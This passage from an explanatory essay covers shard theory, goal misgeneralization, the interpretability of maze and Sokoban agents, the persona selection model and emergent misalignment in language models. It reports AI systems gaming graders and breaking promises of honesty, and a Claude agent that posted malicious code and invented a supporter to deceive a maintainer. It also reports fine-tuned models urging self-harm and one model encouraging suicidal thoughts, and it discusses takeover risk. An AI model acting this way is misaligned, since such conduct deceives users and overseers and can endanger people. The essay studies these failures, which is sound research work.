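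Turner also restricted his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions without using a model of what the actions lead to. He agrees that AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Armstrong used to defend the orthogonality thesis, would optimize reward, because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. People plan with a model at least some of the time. Although few people take heroin, Turner suspects that most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. He infers that reward is usually a weak motive in people, alongside stronger ones.

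### Separability and the unified agent

Shard theory holds that values and skills develop through the same learning process, though it doesn't claim that they can't be separated. It also holds that a value depends on learned concepts. As Udell puts it, a shard can't be sensitive to something that the network doesn't represent anywhere. The same was true of the utility function in the marsh example.

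But a value can depend on a concept without being part of the same circuit. In one possibility Udell describes, all shards share the same feature detectors, the parts of the network that recognize things, so one world model informs every shard. In the other, each shard has its own detectors, so some of the learner's knowledge is available only while that shard is active. In the first case, an engineer might weaken the sweet shard and leave a child who still knew about sweets but no longer bothered to get them. In the second, weakening the shard would also destroy some of the child's knowledge. A real network could fall anywhere between the two, and the theory doesn't predict where.

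When shards share a world model and bid for plans in a common planner, the shards supply the goals and the planner works out how to achieve them. This resembles the drive-and-planner picture, except that the goals are numerous and learned, their influence varies with context, and later rewards can change them.

Shard theory also does not rule out a unified agent. Introducing a podcast interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or more like a mishmash of desires. On Udell's account, the mishmash could turn into something like the optimizer. He describes shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent with limited capacity. A brain could not store a ranking of all possible worlds, but it could store a few shards that each represent part of that ranking.

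The agent would then be more unified the better its shards work together. Someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars has poorly coordinated shards. The other shards keep the drinking shard inactive by avoiding its triggers, but it takes over whenever a trigger appears. With better coordination, the same person might settle on a rule about drinking and follow it everywhere. Udell thinks that perfectly coordinated shards would behave roughly like a maximizer of one blended utility function.

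Shards that can look ahead have an advantage in this process. Udell imagines a student who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a prestigious law school because going there would make it worse. The egotistical shard then doesn't get the rewards that would have strengthened it. In a toy example, two shards start with equal influence, and the far-sighted one's score rises by 1 each round while the other's stays the same. Under the logistic formula used for the child's reaching, the far-sighted shard determines the choice about 95% of the time after three rounds.

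Udell is hopeful about AI. If training produces some shards that care about people, along with many strange ones, the caring shards might bargain on our behalf as the system becomes more intelligent, and even a small share of a very large future would be worth having. But the law student's example shows that a shard can lose influence without any bargain. If an AI's kindness were a simple reflex and its stranger aims were far-sighted, the kindness could fade as the egotism did.

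### Objections from genetics, precedent and vagueness

Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, objects that many human values are substantially heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for much of the variation between people. This seems odd if most of the brain's circuits start out random and experience shapes them. Political attitudes, for example, are heritable even though no gene contains a concept of a political party.

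In reply to this kind of objection, Turner argues that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, though our ancestors had no use for algebra and are unlikely to have evolved circuits for it. Genes might affect how fast particular brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect, and those differences would show up in whatever the regions later learned. A commenter on Miller's essay added that describing the inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code, whereas describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion connections between neurons, so genes can't specify each connection.

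These replies show that heritable values can also be learned, but not that differences in people's reward histories explain most of the differences in their values. High heritability makes that explanation less likely. The problem is smaller for AI, because developers choose the reward rule, the learning algorithm and the data, which together correspond to much of what genes and upbringing supply in people.

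Another criticism is that the true parts of the theory were already known. One critic traced most of them to research on predictive models of the brain and to theories that treat the mind as several competing agents. The same critic found the newer claims, including the genome argument, mostly confused, and complained that new vocabulary had cut the theory off from relevant research. A more sympathetic reader saw a resemblance to an existing account of the lamprey, in which brain regions for feeding, fleeing and nesting send competing bids to the striatum and the strongest one wins. Turner, who became frustrated by claims that everyone already knew all this, thinks the theory is distinctive in emphasizing how intelligence grows out of interlocking circuits. A lack of originality wouldn't make the theory false, and the lamprey account gives some independent support to the idea of bidding.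 But shard theorists can claim less credit for evidence that also fits the older theories.

The most damaging complaint is that shard theory is imprecise. It has no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given network. Its defenders can therefore explain almost any behaviour afterwards by proposing another shard, much as a defender of innate drives can always propose another drive. Pope and Turner hope that developers will learn to choose an AI's values by choosing its rewards. That would require reliably predicting values from rewards, and even very small networks can be unpredictable. One critic trained several on the same arithmetic task, with the same data and settings, and found that they learned different internal methods depending on their random starting weights.

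Udell wrote in 2022 that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out". He also noted that the theory doesn't explain well how adults get better at working out which of their past decisions caused a bad result, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. The inborn reward circuits can't have learned to assign blame more accurately, because they lack the necessary concepts, so something else must be training the shards. Turner later said he had burned out before getting past the basics of the theory, and he moved on to experiments on networks.

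In Byrnes's model, inborn circuits keep correcting learned values throughout life, which raises a different problem. Suppose a lawyer has learned to expect a pleasure of 8 from winning a case, but wins now produce only 2. If each win moves the prediction halfway to the real value, it falls to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75. The lawyer's enthusiasm fades even though no other value opposed it. Shard theorists can point out that people avoid many experiences that would change them, such as taking heroin. But a lawyer can't pursue wins in court and avoid finding out how winning feels.

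If a language model's weights no longer change after training, nothing corrects its values, whether they are good or bad. A system that kept learning from reward after release would be more like the lawyer, and its early behaviour would be a poorer guide to its later aims.

### Whether trained models seek high scores

Researchers can now test a prediction from Turner's 2022 essay. A model whose goal is to do its job and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as doing the job earns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

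The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training documents instead of putting the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognize the prompt as a test. They gave the leadership the opposite preference because a model that read only about the grader might infer that its developers wanted the same thing, and follow the grader to please them.

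Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models were checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a run that improved the skills of OpenAI's o3 without any safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The table gives the share of attempts in which each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
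|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training on rewards thus made honesty depend much more on what the model thought would score well. The researchers found a similar trend, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, in harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against the company's leaders. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and leaders. This makes it less likely that training merely made the model easier to influence with documents.

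The researchers also tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. Another copy, trained to cheat on tests, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

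Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from other models. In one o3 transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model noticed data showing that the grader rewarded even ones and disregarded the user's request. The researchers chose that example for its clarity, but checkpoints from the same training run reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to detect this. In about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation evidently helped it score well.

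Turner had already revised his view in 2025. His original argument assumed that a network has no concept of reward early in training, so reward can't strengthen thoughts about it. That may be true of a baby or a simple robot, but before its reward training begins, a language model learns from a lot of text about rewards, graders and AIs that chase reward. So thoughts such as "what will the grader check?" can occur from the start of reward training, and reward can strengthen them.

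He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a true reward optimizer. He distinguishes wanting the reward signal for its own sake from specification gaming, which is meeting the scoring rule in an unintended way. For instance, a model might write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He regards most reported cheating as specification gaming. An earlier Anthropic experiment led a model by stages towards rewriting its own reward function, but the model almost never rewrote it.

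The o3 results don't refute that prediction. The late checkpoint broke a promise to finish a task, which is different from giving up the task to get a reward, and it didn't interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that please the grader for some other end, such as avoiding modification. But the results are strong evidence against the reassuring reading of the 2022 essay, that a trained model would care mostly about its tasks and little about how people score them.

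These findings fit shard theory's mechanism better than its forecast. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but follow simpler habits in ordinary conversation. A shard related to graders would produce this pattern. However, shard theorists didn't predict such a shard, and because the theory can explain both a model that ignores its score and one that seeks it, neither result gives it much support.

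At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published the same month, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

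In Field's account, Christiano and Hinton attribute the danger partly to training that rewards a model for high scores instead of teaching it to help people, including the training on human feedback that Christiano pioneered. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. A score-seeking model behaves well only while its graders can recognize good work, which gets harder as the work exceeds what people can check.

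In Toronto, Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge, and when a human maintainer got in the way, it invented a supporter to argue that the code was reasonable. This is alarming, but it doesn't show whether the agent wanted a high score. A strong learned tendency to finish tasks, with too little concern for the people in the way, could have led to the same deception.

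## Whether goals can be separated from skills in theory and in small networks

Shard theory holds that values and skills form through the same learning process. It is a short step from there to saying that a system's goals can't be separated from its intelligence, but that claim can mean four different things. Take a pastry chef who knows how to bake and wants to please her customers:

- Goals and skills might not differ in concept, so that nobody could describe what the chef wants without describing what she can do.
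- Behaviour might not reveal which is which. A customer who gets a burnt cake can't tell whether she lacked the skill or didn't care.
- The brain might not store them apart. In that case no injury could remove her wish to please people and leave her baking intact.
- They might not develop apart. The praise that taught her to bake may also have taught her to care about customers.

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The heart and the liver grow from the same embryo, but a surgeon can replace either one. And even if a programmer kept a chess robot's utility function in a labelled file, someone who saw only the robot's moves would still have to guess what the file contained.

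The conceptual question is the easiest. The two machines that disagreed about the marsh made identical forecasts, so we can describe each one's goal without mentioning any difference in ability. The research below assumes this distinction and bears on the other three questions.

### One behaviour, many goals

Suppose someone picks cake over salad 80% of the time. A common model of imperfect choice, the softmax rule, gives the probability as

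P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × Δ))

Here Δ is how much more the person values cake than salad, and β is their rationality, or how reliably they choose what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the option they value more. Choosing cake 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1, so β × Δ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. We can work out this product from their choices, but not β or Δ separately.

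| Rationality (β) | Preference for cake (Δ) | Product | P(cake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 1.39 | 80% |
| −1 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |

The person in the first row barely prefers cake but chooses very carefully. The person in the third row loves cake and chooses carelessly. The person in the last row prefers salad but tends to pick what they like less. Someone who wanted to help would treat these people very differently, and would take the cake away from the last one.

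Observing more choices helps only a little. If the person also picks soup over salad 60% of the time, the product of β and soup's advantage over salad is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so cake's advantage over salad is about 3.4 times soup's. That ratio holds for any nonzero β that is the same for every choice. But the overall strength and direction of the preferences remain unknown.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result that doesn't depend on the softmax rule. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy, a complete rule for what the person does. Even an observer who knew the whole policy could not rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn it into that policy. Three very simple pairs fit anyone:

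- The person wants nothing (R is zero everywhere), and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational, and R gives one point for whatever they actually do. Every apparent mistake was what they wanted.
- The person always does what they want least, and R takes away one point for whatever they actually do.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. By this measure the three silly accounts are very simple, since they need little beyond the policy. A sensible account needs much more detail, because it has to specify the size of each human bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect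 seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, because nobody has an exact definition of a sensible account.

The argument about reversed preferences is more rigorous. For any planner p, −p is the planner that responds to each reward as p would to its opposite. If planner p and reward R fit someone's behaviour, then −p and −R fit it too, because the two minus signs cancel. The minus signs also add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real preferences from their exact opposite.

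Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's wants or rationality, which the observer cannot get from observing behaviour. One example is that adults with time to think tend to choose food they like. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some such assumptions.

One online critic objected that the argument would apply equally to physics, where scientists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. If so, the problem is more widespread but still unsolved. A more important limit is that the result covers only behaviour, and an engineer could still open the chess robot's file. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a network mixes its goals with its skills. It does mean that developers who test only a system's behaviour must assume something about its competence,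 because a system that fails a task may have been unable or unwilling to do it.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its reward was for. In the main example, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

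The agent kept its skill after the change but didn't pursue the intended goal, which it had probably never learned. In training, running to the right earned exactly the same reward as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

Changes to the training fixed much of the problem. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became far more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, and learned to go for the coin even though it received no reward information there.

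*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares standard training, which maximizes average reward, with training that minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level, however rare. If the coin is out of place in one level in 100, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1% of its average reward, so standard training does little to correct it. In small grid worlds, methods based on minimizing the largest shortfall produced the wrong goal less often than standard training, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

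The agents' behaviour in these studies revealed something about their goals, but only when combined with an assumption. To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a rule with no goal. In a grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and a probability of about 7% for the path of an agent that got stuck. The method assumes that an agent with a goal usually takes actions that serve it, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

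The CoinRun experiment is weaker evidence on whether the network stores goals and skills separately, because an agent that had merely learned to run right and jump over things would behave the same way without storing any goal. One further test does bear on storage. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was in view. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving behind the spot the critic rated highest. The actor and the critic had learned different goals from the same rewards, whereas in LeCun's proposed design a critic helps guide the planner.

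Another of their agents got a reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory. It kept pursuing keys it couldn't use, so training had apparently turned collecting keys from an instrumental goal into a final one. This suggests that an agent's goals can develop out of the skills it needs for a task.

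### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later study that Turner supervised, examined the inside of a similar agent. This was a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

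Using three distances measured in each maze, the researchers predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. The network was therefore more likely to reach cheese just behind a wall than cheese that was the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line. This looks like the effect of a shard, though an improvement of 11 percentage points leaves much of the network's behavior unexplained.

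The researchers found 11 channels about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an image of the maze. That stage of the network has 32,768 activations, and raising a single one in one channel often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese.

They also replaced the activations in all 11 channels with activations from other mazes. At the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, this changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This suggests the channels carried mostly the cheese's location but also a little other information.

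The researchers could only partly control the agent. They measured how likely it was to go straight to a chosen square, averaged over the maze. Editing one channel gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself gave a higher score, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Subtracting the pattern of activations associated with cheese made the agent less likely to seek it, but adding the pattern didn't make it more likely.

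These edits probably didn't change the network's preferences. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, which is part of the network's world model. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The experiment therefore shows that this network stores the location of a goal in a few accessible places. It doesn't show where, or whether, the network separately stores its preference for cheese over the corner. It also provides little evidence about how that preference developed, because the researchers studied a network that had finished training.

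### A planner that nobody programmed

The maze and CoinRun agents may have been relying on reflexes. Relying on reflexes is harder in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several teams have studied a type of network that learns the game from reward, without a built-in world model or search procedure.

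*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's activations predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to compute.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, then altered the plans. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations where the agent would go and which way it would push each box. They added the patterns the probes had learned back into the network, in puzzles with both a short and a long solution. Adding them at the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns.

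*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network plans. Some of the network's channels mark the squares where a box will move up, down, left or right. The network starts paths from the boxes and from the targets and extends them until they meet. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. If there are two possible paths for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the paths reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

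A network trained only on reward can therefore contain a real planner, not only reflexes. But this planner doesn't have the separate source of goals that the drive-and-planner picture describes. The path channels hold the plan and also serve to rate the options, and the connections between them contain part of the network's knowledge of what each move does.

The network's preference for short routes is especially hard to separate from its skill. In training, each step lowered the score by 0.1 points, so shorter solutions scored higher. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the ratings in the path channels do not depend on a path's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. To remove this preference, an engineer would have to change how the planner searches, because there is no stored penalty to delete. The targets are easier to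 separate from the skill, since a few channels mainly record where they are.

An observer could easily conclude from the agent's behaviour alone that it dislikes extra steps, as its training reward would suggest. Only a study of its insides showed that the preference came from the timing of the search. Bush and colleagues found that the plans became readable at around the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. This shows how a skill developed, but the agent had the same task throughout, so the finding provides little evidence about whether a goal could have developed separately.

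### Giving a toy agent a new goal

If a planner had a separate goal, engineers might be able to find it and replace it. The researcher John Wentworth suggested this in 2022 under the name "retargeting the search". *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* points out that the engineers would also need to know which goal they wanted and how the agent encoded it.

The post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, from June 2025, describes an attempt to change the goals of a network with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax. In this Minecraft-like game, the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The researcher first trained probes to predict from the network's activations what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. The probes predicted well, but so did probes given only the game's current state, so the result gave no evidence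 that the agent represented a goal internally. Adding the probes' patterns to the agent's activations also didn't make it pursue other goals.

The researcher then trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, for example only for killing cows or only for making torches, and transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons. When the researcher transferred the weights for two tasks at once, the agent usually pursued both.

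This suggests that small sets of weights can control which task the agent pursues, but it doesn't prove that the agent stores its goals apart from its skills. The experiment measured reward, and an agent might kill more cows because it was more inclined to or because it had become better at it. Most of the tasks were already useful in the ordinary game, which makes it more likely that the weights redirected existing skills. Even then, the weights could control which goal the agent pursues without storing the goal itself. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular tasks rather than a general planner that someone could direct toward any goal.

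### How the first goal affects the second

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied development more directly. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies on a second kind, which gave them 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape it had never seen in training.

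The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the same softmax rule as in the cake example. For 89.73% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. A short list of numbers can therefore summarize much of what an agent pursues, even in situations it wasn't trained on. But the scores don't separate preference from rationality, because each difference between two scores is a product like the 1.39 for cake.

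After retraining, agents still valued features of their first object, even when the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and gained much less interest in the new features. For instance, an agent that learned to reach red crosses and then red rings would gain relatively little interest in rings. The update rule for the child and the sweet suggests why. When an agent already reaches for something nearly every time, another reward changes very little. Swapping the order of the two training stages could therefore produce quite different preferences.

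The agents presumably reused their ability to get through mazes when they learned the second goal, so skill and goal could develop separately to some extent. But a developer who retrains a system can't assume that the new goal will be independent of earlier training.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through one training run. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way when it could. In the last stage it went directly to the cheese. At each transition, its performance improved sharply and a measure of its policy's complexity rose.

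If training had stopped early, the agent would have seemed to want to reach the corner. It is unclear whether the final transition gave it a new goal or only the skill to pursue an old one. An agent that wanted cheese but couldn't yet steer towards it might also have gone to the corner, because the cheese was most likely to be there. Without a way to tell goals from skills in behaviour, it is hard to say which developed first.

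### From small networks to large ones

The Sokoban network shows that training on reward can produce a planner. The Craftax agent apparently lacks one, but that is no evidence that larger systems do too. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The Sokoban network is also unusually easy to interpret. It applies the same calculation to every square and stores its plans in grids that match the board, so a researcher can see a route as a line of active squares. The goals in these games are mostly objects or places. An aim such as being honest with a customer has no position on a grid, so researchers could not redirect it by changing a location.

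Language models have also already learned from a vast amount of text when reward training begins, whereas the game-playing agents learned about one small world while they were learning what to pursue in it. The Craftax post suggests this might make large models easier to redirect, because they may already have learned goals about anything people would want them to pursue.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent would try to stop its goal from being changed. A maze network whose input contains only walls, cheese and its own position cannot represent an engineer who is about to edit it.

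## Values and skills in language models

A language model, unlike a maze network, can represent an engineer who is about to edit it, because it has learned from text in which people describe editing AIs. During pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of documents. If it gave the actual next word a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which each update reduces slightly.

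The penalty works the same way whatever the text is about. A model needs arithmetic to predict the result of 347 × 28. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict what David does, a model needs some idea of what he wants and how far he would go to get it. The same updates therefore encode facts, skills and the characters of many people, real and invented, in the same weights.

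In the next phase, called post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the answers they prefer. The model starts this phase already highly skilled and able to imitate characters with almost any goal, and post-training makes one of those characters the default. The chess robot, by contrast, starts with a goal and works out how to achieve it.

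### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call this account the persona selection model, and say that others had its main ideas before them. A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model has learned to simulate. According to the account, post-training refines the Assistant persona, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves.

This leads to a prediction about training. If developers train a model to give a certain answer, the Assistant should become more like the kind of character who would give it. One can write this as a rule for updating odds:

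new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | careful)

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99 that the Assistant is a malicious programmer rather than a careful one. When someone requests ordinary code, a careful programmer leaves in a serious security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. One training example with such a hole multiplies the odds by 50, raising the probability of malice from 1% to 34%. A second example raises it to 96%. But if the user asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both would write it equally often, so the odds wouldn't change. These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat real training as exactly this kind of update.

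Some of the evidence comes from the models' behaviour. In an answer about why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as a human author would. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

Evidence from inside the networks suggests that the Assistant character grew out of helpful human characters that the models had already learned. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. The roles differed mainly along a single direction, with the ordinary Assistant near one end, close to reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues then shifted the activations of two models that had only been pre-trained toward the Assistant end, and the models began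 to describe themselves more like therapists and consultants.

The character can also change during a conversation, whereas the chess robot's utility function would stay the same. In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the Assistant end, although nobody had changed their weights. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

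### Whether something else is behind the character

Some people agree that the Assistant is a character but think that an alien agent is playing it. They picture the language model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a mask. Much of the drive-and-planner picture would apply to such an agent, because it would have its own aims and would behave in a friendly way only to achieve them. The view at the opposite extreme is that the language model is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the characters can have aims.

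Marks and colleagues also describe positions in between. Suppose a model has learned to imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The model would then mislead its users even though neither character lied, and someone who studied only the characters' honesty would miss this.

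Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual dialogue formatting. The model treated the request as part of a programming file and wrote the rest of the file. A text predictor would do this, but it would be odd behaviour for an agent with its own agenda.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether its next task was a probability puzzle (heads) or helping to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was meant to be the user's, which counts against the idea that a trained model is still purely a predictor. Marks and colleagues point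 out that each of the rival views can explain this result, for example by the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and how long it will hold. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so training on reward can produce goal-directed behaviour with no persona to imitate. More post-training gives language models more opportunity to develop aims in this way. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their account becoming less useful, but they think it plausible that this will happen.

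### Hostility from insecure code

Much of the case for the persona account rests on a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on a set of coding tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it.

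The model then became hostile on subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

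Betley's team also trained models on two control sets, and neither produced the hostility. One contained secure code. The other contained the original insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a lesson on security. Since the insecure code was the same as in the main experiment, the difference must have come from the requests, which changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

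Training on harmful advice has a similar effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% for copies trained on good advice in the same fields.

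Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler patterns called features. One feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the normal GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common. The researchers also produced the effect in versions of the reasoning model o3-mini by training them only with rewards for insecure code or bad advice. In its written reasoning, one of these models mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

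Vetter and colleagues traced similar features in other models to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably make a model hostile, but training on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. The persona account would explain this by saying that a villainous answer in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a story about a villain is not. Vetter and colleagues suggest more cautiously that either the answer format or the AI's phrasing made the difference.

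### How far the hostility spreads

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Reports that the effect is easy to reverse may need correcting. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the hostility by training a model on 120 examples of secure code, but Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

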